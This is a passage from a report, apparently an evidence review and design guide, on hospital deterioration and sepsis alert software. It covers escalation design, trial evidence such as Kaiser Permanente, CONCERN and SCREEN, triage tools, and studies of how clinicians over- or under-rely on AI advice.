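Alerts can go to a rapid response team, which has the skills to treat the patient and may defer less to the ward doctor than a junior nurse would. Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis had already found that alerts to ward nurses did not improve outcomes. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) tested alerts at the same hospital that went to a response nurse, who had no other clinical duties and had to respond within 20 minutes. The trial hid the alerts for a control group. Response nurses called the treating doctor for 29% of the 286 patients in the alert group and 20% of the 285 controls. Patients in the alert group were also more likely to have their oxygen level monitored, but rates of transfer to intensive care and death were almost the same in both groups.

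Two other hospitals sent abnormal vital signs straight to the response team instead of waiting for a ward nurse to call. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) found in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* that notifications at a British hospital rose from 189 to 232 per 1,000 patients. In Riyadh, Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022) found in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* that resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days. Both studies were before-and-after comparisons, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

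### The phone calls behind Sepsis Watch

A remote nurse can screen out false alerts before they reach the ward, as Kaiser Permanente's nurses do for Advance Alert Monitor. Screening takes a lot of work. At Duke, Sepsis Watch recalculates each patient's risk every hour, and a separate program checks every five minutes whether anyone already meets the sepsis criteria. A rapid response nurse, who also has duties elsewhere in the hospital, follows the results on a tablet, reviews the patient's record and phones the emergency physician. The physician must review the case and agree before the nurse can move the patient to the treatment list.

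The team designed the workload for one nurse, with no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. In the silent test, about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and another seven were at high risk. The plan left out the effort of persuading doctors to listen. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians a few months after the launch. To reduce interruptions, nurses saved up calls about patients in the same part of the department and avoided phoning just before a shift change. They also mentioned details from the chart to show that they had read it.

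These habits made the calls more welcome but also delayed some of them. Nurses sometimes waited for more test results before phoning about a high-risk patient, and one said that a doctor busy with an emergency might be out of reach for an hour or two, which is a large part of the warning time when a model predicts four hours ahead. Some doctors feared a malpractice claim if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. One nurse said she never argued with a doctor who wasn't worried, because she was looking at a screen and the doctor had seen the patient.

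Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this "repair work" and argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue it. A hospital that copies the design should count the calls as part of the nurse's job and make sure doctors know to expect them. Several nurses enjoyed the role, and doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a person. However, four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop the programme, which may have made the accounts more favourable.

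Duke removed intermediaries where it could. Response nurses used to phone a charge nurse about overdue treatment, but now call the patient's own nurse. The record also lists which doctor to call first.

The newer deterioration programme sends a nurse to the patient before anyone phones a doctor. The model updates its scores every 20 minutes and pages the charge nurse of the response team at the main hospital, or a rounding nurse at Duke Raleigh Hospital. The Raleigh nurse reads the chart and briefly assesses the patient at the bedside. If the patient is getting worse, the nurse calls the rapid response team and consults the attending physician. If the nurse is only concerned, they tell the first-call doctor and the bedside nurse. Either way, the patient stays on the nurse's round for the next 24 hours, and the nurse writes a note. Nurses there get only 2.3 pages a day, and their leaders compare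 the pages with the notes to see whether repeat pages lead to any action. Duke is still studying whether the programme prevents deterioration.

### When nobody responds

An escalation rule sends an unanswered alert to someone else, but that person may not answer either. *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors* (Joshi, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2022) tested such a rule on a surgical unit in London. A sensor sent an alert to the nurse's smartphone when a vital sign stayed abnormal for ten minutes. The system sent a reminder after 15 minutes and alerted the senior nurse after 30. Staff never acknowledged 23 of the 51 alerts and took more than two and a half hours, on average, to acknowledge the others. The most common reply was that the patient had been eating, talking or sleeping, so many alerts were probably unimportant, whichever nurse received them.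 The same hospital has since planned a randomised trial, *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, which will compare monitors with and without alerts in 200 patients.

An acknowledgement is also poor evidence of whether or when a clinician responded. In the Florida study, clinicians had to log in to the record to acknowledge an alert, and when they completed the recommended sepsis treatment, they had often done so before logging in. A clinician can also press "accept" and then forget the patient. An escalation clock should therefore keep running until someone records a bedside assessment.

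### A specification for one ward

The following design is for an invented 30-bed surgical ward with a deterioration model and a budget of two alerts a day. Each alert pages the rapid response nurse on duty, on a device that nurses hand over at each shift change, so the page can't go to someone who has gone home. The 20-minute limit comes from the St Louis trial, and the other times are starting points for the hospital to test.

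| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The score crosses the threshold, and the system pages the response nurse. |
| 02:05 | If the nurse has not accepted, the system repeats the page and also alerts the ward's charge nurse. |
| 02:10 | If neither has accepted, the hospital operator phones the critical-care doctor on duty. |
| 02:20 | If nobody has recorded a bedside assessment, the operator phones that doctor, even if someone accepted the page. |

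The charge nurse and the doctor will often be needed as backups. Suppose the response nurse covers ten such wards and spends 30 minutes on each alert. Twenty alerts a day would take ten hours, so about 40% of new alerts would arrive while the nurse was busy with an earlier one. The hospital has to give both backups enough time to respond, or employ a second response nurse.

The message gives the bed, the latest abnormal vital signs with their times, any missing blood test and the instruction to assess the patient by 02:20. Patients with moderate scores appear only on a worklist that the response nurse reviews twice a shift. The system sends no alerts about patients on comfort care. It holds back repeat alerts for six hours after the bedside assessment, not after the page, so an unanswered alert never blocks the next one. If the software produces no scores for 40 minutes, it notifies the ward,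 and staff rely on NEWS2 until it recovers. Sepsis Watch was available for 99.34% of its six-month pilot and down for about 29 hours.

For each alert, the system stores the score, the measurements behind it, the times of delivery, acceptance and every escalation, and the name of each person contacted. The nurse adds when they assessed the patient, what they found, whom they told and what they decided, with a reason if they decided to do nothing. The system also logs each alert it suppressed and the rule it applied, so that anyone reviewing a death can tell whether the model failed to flag the patient or the alert was suppressed.

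## Whether these systems improve patient outcomes

Alerts take staff time, so hospitals need evidence that they help patients. Accuracy studies can't provide this, because a correct alert doesn't help the patient if the doctor already knew about the problem or had no time to act. Several large studies have found fewer deaths after hospitals introduced these systems, but nearly all of these studies tested a whole programme of software, staff and training, and most did not randomly assign patients or wards to it.

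### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

The largest of these studies, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In‑Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020), covers Advance Alert Monitor, which Kaiser Permanente introduced at 19 Californian hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. The model sends an alert when a ward patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours reaches 8%. At that threshold, it produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of deteriorations.

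Ward staff never see the score. The remote nurse contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assesses the patient and calls the physician. The physician can move the patient to intensive care, start other urgent treatment or ask for a palliative care consultation. The remote nurse follows the case to check that staff complete the agreed steps. Each hospital had rapid response nurses on duty around the clock, with no patients of their own.

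The researchers compared 15,487 hospitalisations in which an alert went out with 28,462 in which the patient's stored data would have triggered one but the hospital did not yet have the programme. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other differences, patients in the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days (relative risk 0.84, with a plausible range of 0.78 to 0.90). Before adjustment, 17.7% of patients in the programme went to intensive care, compared with 20.9% of the comparison group, and survivors went home after 6.5 days, compared with 7.2 in the comparison group.

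The staggered launch makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. At most points in the study, some hospitals had the programme and others did not, so a general improvement in hospital care would have shown up in both groups. But only the first three hospitals started in random order. Managers scheduled the other 16 by geography and by when setup teams were available, and hospitals that were ready earlier may have been improving for other reasons. The 16% result also reflects the whole programme, so a hospital that bought a similar model but sent its alerts to busy ward nurses would have no reason to expect the same effect.

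### RWJBarnabas and the Epic Deterioration Index

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) used the Epic Deterioration Index, software that many other hospitals already own, at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. It set the index to recalculate every 15 minutes and to notify the rapid response team automatically when a patient entered the highest-risk category. It first refined the alerts at its main academic hospital, trained clinicians, and then quickly extended the system to the other ten hospitals.

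A study published in NEJM AI in July 2026 covered 23,132 high-risk patients. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

Some of the fall in deaths reflects a change in the patients. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw data, but by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. The adjusted figure would still mean about three fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, while about 12 more stays per 100 included a team call. If the additional calls were the only cause, about one in four would have saved a life, which seems too many. Teams may also have reached other patients sooner, and staff may have become more alert to deterioration generally. Or the adjustment may not have accounted for every change in the patients. For example, if staff began to record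 vital signs more often, the software would probably detect more brief abnormal readings. Patients who were less ill would then enter the high-risk group, and its death rate would fall even if no lives were saved.

The researchers credit the combination of education, awareness, alerts and automatic notification. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

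### COMPOSER and the deaths that were expected

Boussina and colleagues studied COMPOSER, which sends its alerts to nurses, at two emergency departments in San Diego. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before its launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after. They report that the in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower after the launch, equivalent to 22 fewer deaths over five months.

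The reported 1.9-point reduction is the difference between the recorded death rate of 9.5% and the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted for those five months if the hospital had not launched COMPOSER. The recorded rate fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The model adjusted for seasons, trends and how ill the patients were, which is reasonable because sepsis deaths vary over the year. But more than half of the reported benefit comes from a predicted rise in deaths that did not occur, and the predicted rate could plausibly have been as low as 9.8%.

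Treatment also improved slightly. The share of patients who received all the recommended sepsis care rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, and the share who got antibiotics on time rose from 82.8% to 84.6%. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that mainly serves poorer patients. The researchers did not measure what happened to patients who had an alert but no sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics. They say that no other improvement project was running at the time, which removes one alternative explanation. However, five months is short enough that the novelty of the launch could have affected how staff behaved.

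### Separating the model from the staff who came with it

When a hospital introduces a model, a response team and training in the same month, a before-and-after study can at best estimate their combined effect. Statistical adjustment cannot separate their individual effects, because no patients had one without the others. Staggering the start dates across hospitals, as Kaiser Permanente did, helps to rule out a general trend but does not separate the effects either.

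To measure the effect of the alerts alone, researchers need a control group with the same staff but no alerts. The St Louis trial, which sent alerts to a response nurse, had such a group and found almost no difference in deaths or transfers. But with 571 patients, it could have missed a benefit as large as the one at Kaiser Permanente.

Randomised trials don't support crediting the staff alone for better outcomes. Yin and colleagues combined three trials of rapid response teams and similar services, which relied on fixed rules for calling help, and found no clear reduction in cardiac arrests (an odds ratio of 0.94, with a plausible range of 0.77 to 1.14). Teams and models may work only in combination, with a good model directing the team to the right patients. Or the non-randomised studies may exaggerate the benefit. A hospital can learn something about its own case by starting the team and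 the training first, while the model runs without showing alerts to staff, and switching on the alerts some months later.

Controls can also separate the effect of the software from the effect of the checklist it contains. *Digital innovation in healthcare* did this by comparing four English hospital trusts. Two introduced digital sepsis screening, one introduced a paper version, and the fourth introduced electronic records without a screening tool.

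### Why prompt answers go with better survival

The sepsis model TREWS issues alerts for clinicians to evaluate. Roy Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, after adjustment for differences between the patients. The relative reduction was 18.7%, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, so the two death rates were roughly 14% and 18%.

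All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares fast and slow responses to TREWS and has no group treated without it. Even if speed explained the whole difference, a hospital could conclude only that responding sooner helps. It could not estimate from this study how many lives it would save by installing the system.

Speed may not be the cause, either. As Freethink points out, alerts may wait longer where the care team is small or overwhelmed, and patients there could do worse with or without an alert. The invented figures below show how large this effect can be. In this example, the alert has no effect, and a patient's chance of dying depends only on the ward.

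| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed wards, answered promptly | 800 | 112 | 14% |
| Well-staffed wards, answered late | 200 | 28 | 14% |
| Stretched wards, answered promptly | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Stretched wards, answered late | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| All answered promptly | 1,100 | 172 | 15.6% |
| All answered late | 900 | 168 | 18.7% |

The alert has no effect, but it appears to lower mortality by three percentage points because most of the prompt responses came from the better wards. Researchers can correct for this if they know how well staffed each ward was at the time, but hospital records seldom show how busy a nurse was at a given hour.

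The patient's condition also affects how fast clinicians respond. They confirm an alert quickly for someone with a high fever and an obvious infection, but hesitate over a confused patient with no fever. This makes prompt responses look more beneficial than they are if the doubtful cases tend to die more often, and less beneficial if the obvious cases are the sickest. There is some sign of this problem in the San Diego data. Antibiotics came early for patients whose nurse promised to tell the doctor, but almost as early for those whose nurse replied that treatment was already under way. The nurse's reply partly reflected how far the doctors had already got with treatment.

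### Patients on either side of the threshold

A regression-discontinuity design can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing patients who score just above the alert threshold with those who score just below it. These patients are much alike, but only those above the threshold trigger an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the most likely reason is the alert and the response to it.

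*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluated a programme in four general medical units at one academic hospital, where an alert from the Epic Deterioration Index led nurses and physicians to follow a shared procedure. The units admitted 9,938 patients during the study, and the main analysis included 963 of them. At the alert threshold, the programme reduced the risk of an escalation in care (a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage points.

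The method is more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, and the researchers found no jump at the threshold in the other patient characteristics they measured. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 20.1 points. It also applies only to patients near the threshold, and the sickest patients score far above it.

The choice of outcome is a bigger problem. If the alert brings a nurse and a doctor to the bedside, they may no longer need to call the rapid response team, and the study counts the avoided call as a success even if the patient did no better. At RWJBarnabas the alert went to the response team, calls rose by half, and the health system cited the rise as part of the reason for its success. Because calls can rise or fall under a good programme, a hospital planning an evaluation should count deaths and cardiac arrests separately from calls.

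### CONCERN

The most encouraging randomised trial tested CONCERN, a model based on nurses' behaviour. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and at unusual times, and writes more in the record. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN turns these patterns into a risk score, updated hourly, that the whole care team can see. The team can therefore learn of a nurse's worry even if the nurse hasn't voiced it.

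The trial randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems either to use the CONCERN score or to continue as usual. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that the trial covered 60,893 hospital encounters over a year. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients in the units using CONCERN died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given moment was 35.6% lower in the CONCERN units.

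That is a very large effect for a score on a screen, and there are reasons for caution. Staff knew which units had the score. Units also differ from one another much more than patients do, so randomising 74 units balances the groups less reliably than randomising 60,000 people would. Stays were 11.2% shorter with CONCERN in the first report, but Yin and colleagues give the corrected figure as 4%. They left the trial out of their main analysis because it mixed intensive care with ordinary units and gave no separate result for the ordinary ones.

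Unexpected transfers to intensive care went up. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed these transfers among the bad outcomes the system was meant to reduce. Deaths fell, so the more likely explanation is that staff moved patients sooner and that this helped them. But the researchers could have claimed either a rise or a fall in transfers as a success, so transfers are a poor measure of benefit.

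### SCREEN

The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia was about as large but used a much simpler alert, without machine learning. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which the alert first ran invisibly on all wards, and then groups of wards switched it on at intervals, in random order, until every ward had it. Critical Care Reviews summarises the results for 60,055 admissions between October 2019 and July 2021. In the last column, a figure below 1 means that the event was less common with the alert on, after adjustment for the date and the ward.

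| | Alert on | Alert hidden | Adjusted ratio (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13) |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
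| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |

The trial reported a 15% reduction in deaths, even though almost the same share of patients died in both groups. In a stepped-wedge trial, most of the data with the alert on come from later months, and in this trial conditions were worse in those months. With the alert on, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% when it was hidden, and more of them had weakened immune systems. If deaths would otherwise have risen, an unchanged death rate is an improvement, but the estimated benefit depends entirely on how well the statistical model estimated what would have happened without the alert during a pandemic.

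The changes in treatment also seem small for a benefit of that size. Critical Care Reviews reports one death avoided per 206 patients screened, which works out at about 140 deaths. Among patients who triggered the alert, 14.4% had intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert and 6.8% when they could not, a difference of about 330 patients. More patients also had antibiotics and blood tests, and nurses may have watched them more closely. Even so, these measures would have had to be remarkably effective to prevent that many deaths.

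The possible harms are plausible because *C. difficile*, a bowel infection, often follows antibiotic treatment, though the fall in drug-resistant bacteria is evidence against them. The trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died the next week counted as a survivor. A commentator in Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* was impressed by the trial at first, but admits to having looked at the relative reduction and overlooked the absolute one. The commentator also criticises the journal for never discussing whether the difference matters clinically.

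### The other randomised trials

Apart from CONCERN and SCREEN, the randomised evidence is limited. Yin and colleagues estimate that the odds of death were 22% higher with predictive models than with usual care, but the plausible range runs from 39% lower to more than double. They estimate that the odds of unplanned transfer to intensive care were 5% lower, with a range from 42% lower to 52% higher. Both ranges are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or harm.

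The estimate for deaths depends on two trials, the one in St Louis and CoMET. CoMET, published in 2026, assigned beds to have a display of the patient's predicted risk or not. Clinicians tended to move patients who looked sicker into the beds with the display, which made the comparison unreliable because deaths among those patients would make the display look harmful. Wearable and other continuous monitors had a more favourable estimate, 30% lower odds of death, but the range again includes no effect. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all of these comparisons as very low, and no trial has compared the three kinds of system directly.

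The evidence that alerts speed up treatment is somewhat better. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports a randomised trial in a Thai emergency department in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. By three hours the gap had narrowed to 5.5 percentage points. When Yin and colleagues combined this trial with an American one, in which the alert also notified a pharmacist, the average time to antibiotics was 11% shorter with alerts, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a delay. Boussina and colleagues also cite a trial of 142 patients in which a sepsis model reduced deaths, though a trial that small can produce a large difference by chance.

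A hospital with staff and a set procedure for responding to alerts can reasonably expect earlier treatment, and has some reason to hope for fewer deaths. A hospital that plans to install only the software has much less reason to expect either benefit.

### Ranking patients at the emergency department door

Triage software produces an output for every patient, whereas a ward model raises no alert for most patients and staff care for them as before. At triage, moving one patient up moves others down. The dangerous error is under-triage, or ranking a sick patient too low. Over-triage, or ranking a patient too high, delays others who may need care more urgently.

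Overall accuracy does not show the difference between the two. Suppose 50 of 1,000 arrivals need urgent care, and a hospital is choosing between two hypothetical tools.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients ranked too low | 10 | 20 |
| Other patients ranked too high | 140 | 50 |
| Patients ranked correctly | 85% | 93% |
| Patients in the fast queue | 180 | 80 |

Tool B is more accurate than tool A but leaves twice as many urgent patients in the slow queue. Tool A is safer if the department can quickly see all 180 patients in its fast queue. If the department can see only 100 of them, in order of arrival, it will see about 22 urgent patients in time. With tool B, it can get through the whole fast queue and see 30. A department therefore needs to know its capacity to judge which tool is safer, and it should measure how long urgent patients wait as well as how they were ranked.

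How a triage tool is designed affects how researchers can test it. TriageGO, which grew out of research at Johns Hopkins, estimates a patient's risk of outcomes such as intensive care or admission and suggests a triage level to the nurse. Researchers can check its predictions against what later happened to the patient, although admission also depends on doctors' habits and free beds. Mednition's KATE reads the triage record, including the nurse's free-text notes, and warns the nurse if the chosen level looks wrong. To test it, researchers need experienced clinicians to judge what the right level would have been, and those clinicians often disagree.

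Neither kind of test can show that patients fare better. To show that, a study has to track how often nurses change a triage level after seeing the software's advice, in which direction, and whether the patients they move up are treated sooner. Amusa and colleagues found no solid data of this kind.

Language models can also assign a triage level from a written description of the patient, but they need stricter testing than a fixed formula. The same model may give the same patient different levels on different attempts, so testers should run each case several times and count how often the level drops. If a nurse wrote the description after deciding that the patient looked ill, the wording may reveal that judgement, and the model will seem better at spotting sick patients than it is when the nurse has misjudged them.

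## Training clinicians when to follow an alert and when to override it

Clinicians may treat a patient because of a false alert, dismiss a true one, or become less watchful because no alert came. Training has to cover all three errors together, because a course that dwells on false alerts may teach staff to dismiss true ones.

Relaxing when there is no alert is the easiest error to overlook, because nothing prompts a decision. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical software, calls this "AI omission trust" and describes it as almost entirely overlooked. The more a clinician trusts a system to find sick patients, the more reassuring the absence of an alert becomes. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model left 875 unflagged, and only 20 of them (about 2%) had sepsis. A nurse who assumed that unflagged patients did not have sepsis would seldom be wrong, but would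 miss 40% of the patients who had it.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by a biased AI model. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

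Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the model was systematically biased, and explanations did not restore it.

Experience gives clinicians only partial protection against following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were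 82% and 46%.

A general course on AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

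The physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73% on average and the others 85%, a 14-point difference after adjustment. Since the advice was wrong in only half of their cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. They were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not help enough to prevent the lower scores.

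At least half of the advice in the mammography and Pakistani experiments was right, but ward alerts can be wrong far more often. A nurse whose alerts are wrong 24 times in 25 is unlikely to trust them too much, and is more likely to dismiss a correct one. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how clinicians respond to triage suggestions and diagnostic advice than to how they respond to ward alerts. They may also apply when a model raises no alert, since the absence of an alert is right most of the time.

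Clinicians can also reject good advice. Medical Economics describes "algorithm aversion", the tendency to distrust and override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* lists frequent false positives and systems that staff find opaque or complicated among the reasons for distrusting sepsis alerts. Distrust caused by false positives is a reasonable response to experience, so a lecture on the value of AI is unlikely to change it.

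### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Researchers at Imperial College London tested physicians in a more realistic setting, with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor and a team member playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, in which a dose was far too high or too low.

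The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior or second opinion, which would probably have caught the error. Junior physicians asked for such help in 70% of cases and senior ones in 28%. With that help, the junior physicians did about as well as the senior ones.

But the physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, about 44 in all, while letting through about 13 unsafe ones. Not every refusal was a mistake, because nobody knows the ideal dose for such patients, and physicians with identical information chose very different ones. But a hospital that measured only how often its staff caught bad advice would miss how often they rejected safe advice.

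Colleagues can also affect the decision. Once per physician, in an unsafe case, the nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both juniors, had decided to stop the recommendation but were persuaded to let it go ahead. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real unit, but it is a reason to train nurses and doctors together.

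Errors would probably be harder to catch in real conditions. The physicians had no time pressure and no other patients, and they knew nobody had yet tested the system on live patients. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may also have made the physicians look better at catching errors than they are.

### Why explanations seldom rescue a decision

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), a study by the Imperial team, found little sign that explanations help clinicians see why a model is wrong. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients on a computer. Seeing an AI recommendation changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with seeing no advice. The change was 85 ml an hour when the recommendation came with a list of the data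 that had most influenced it. The explanation did not make the advice more persuasive, and doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanation were unrelated to whether they followed the advice.

In the later simulation, 19 of the physicians wore eye-tracking glasses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) found that they looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. There was no clear increase in attention to the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule one out. The physicians did not look at the chart or monitor more often, either. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from their own knowledge, without investigating why the system had suggested it.

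Explanations can help when they are quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. By that standard, "breathing rate 28 at 14:00" is a useful explanation because a nurse can count again in a minute, while a chart showing that sodium contributed 12% to the score is not. Staff should learn to treat an explanation as a list of things to recheck at the bedside.

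Explanations may be more useful to the people who select and test a model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted death in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Anyone who saw this would know the model could fail if the hospital changed how it arranged those visits, but the information is much less useful to a nurse answering one alert at night.

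### Does routine use weaken skill?

Clinicians who work with software every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the screen as a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study of colonoscopies done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before they began using the software routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, differences between the patients could explain part of the fall.

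A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
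| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did better with the software, but neither group was significantly better or worse after its removal than before. For all 13 doctors together, the results are compatible with a loss of up to about four percentage points, so a fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in this group, although the two studies counted different growths. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to judge their skill reliably.

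Either result is hard to apply to intensive care. A colonoscopist searches a moving image alone, and the hospital can count what each doctor finds. Recognising deterioration depends on examining and talking to the patient, several people share the task, and the events are rare. Staff still have to take most of the measurements that a ward model uses, so they are more likely to lose the ability to put those measurements together, for example to notice a slow trend or to call for help without a score to justify it. Neither colonoscopy study tested a similar skill.

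### What appropriate reliance looks like

Clinicians rely on advice appropriately when they follow it if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Following a ward alert can mean going to see the patient or starting treatment. Going to see the patient is a reasonable response to most alerts, including many that turn out to be false. The serious errors happen afterwards, when a doctor treats a patient who does not need treatment or fails to treat one who does.

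The table below uses invented figures to show what a doctor did after examining the 125 flagged patients from the earlier example, 30 of whom had sepsis.

| | Treats for sepsis | Does not treat |
|---|---|---|
| Alert right (30 patients) | 27, correctly followed | 3, wrongly overridden |
| Alert wrong (95 patients) | 10, wrongly followed | 85, correctly overridden |

Suppose this doctor, without the alerts, would have treated 18 of the 30 in time and four of the 95 needlessly. With the alerts, nine more patients with sepsis get timely treatment and six more patients get antibiotics they did not need. Most clinicians would accept that trade-off, so the doctor is better off with the alerts despite following ten wrong ones. Training that tried to eliminate all ten of those errors could easily make things worse by leading to more overrides of true alerts.

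The table leaves out the 20 patients with sepsis whom the model never flagged. Suppose the doctor used to recognise 12 of them in time but now recognises only nine, having come to rely on the alerts. The total number treated in time still rises from 30 of 50 to 36, but it would have risen to 39 without this reliance, so a third of the benefit is lost.

A hospital can summarise the table by how often this doctor treats patients when the alert is right (90%) and when it is wrong (11%). Good training widens the gap between these rates. The gap is zero for a doctor who treats every flagged patient or ignores every alert. In the Imperial simulation, physicians let through 71% of the safe recommendations and 17% of the unsafe ones.

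### Teaching the local figures

Staff should know how often the model's alerts are right on their own unit, how many events it misses, and when it is least reliable. For P-WIN in Philadelphia, a trainer could say that one alert in 25 came before an emergency, that the model missed about a quarter of emergencies, and that many of the missed emergencies happened soon after admission. The last fact is the most useful at the bedside, because it means a low score should give a nurse little reassurance about a child who has just arrived.

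The PPV alone can mislead staff. In the example of 1,000 patients, about three in four alerts were wrong, but a flagged patient was still about ten times as likely to have sepsis as an unflagged one, which is a good reason to check on the patient.

There is some evidence that this kind of teaching works. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and found that warnings reduced how much of the bias they picked up. However, the tissue, the diseases and the AI were all fictitious, and participants did not have other patients to care for. A nurse on a night shift may not remember the figures, so they should appear on the alert screen as well as in the course.

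### Judging before seeing the score

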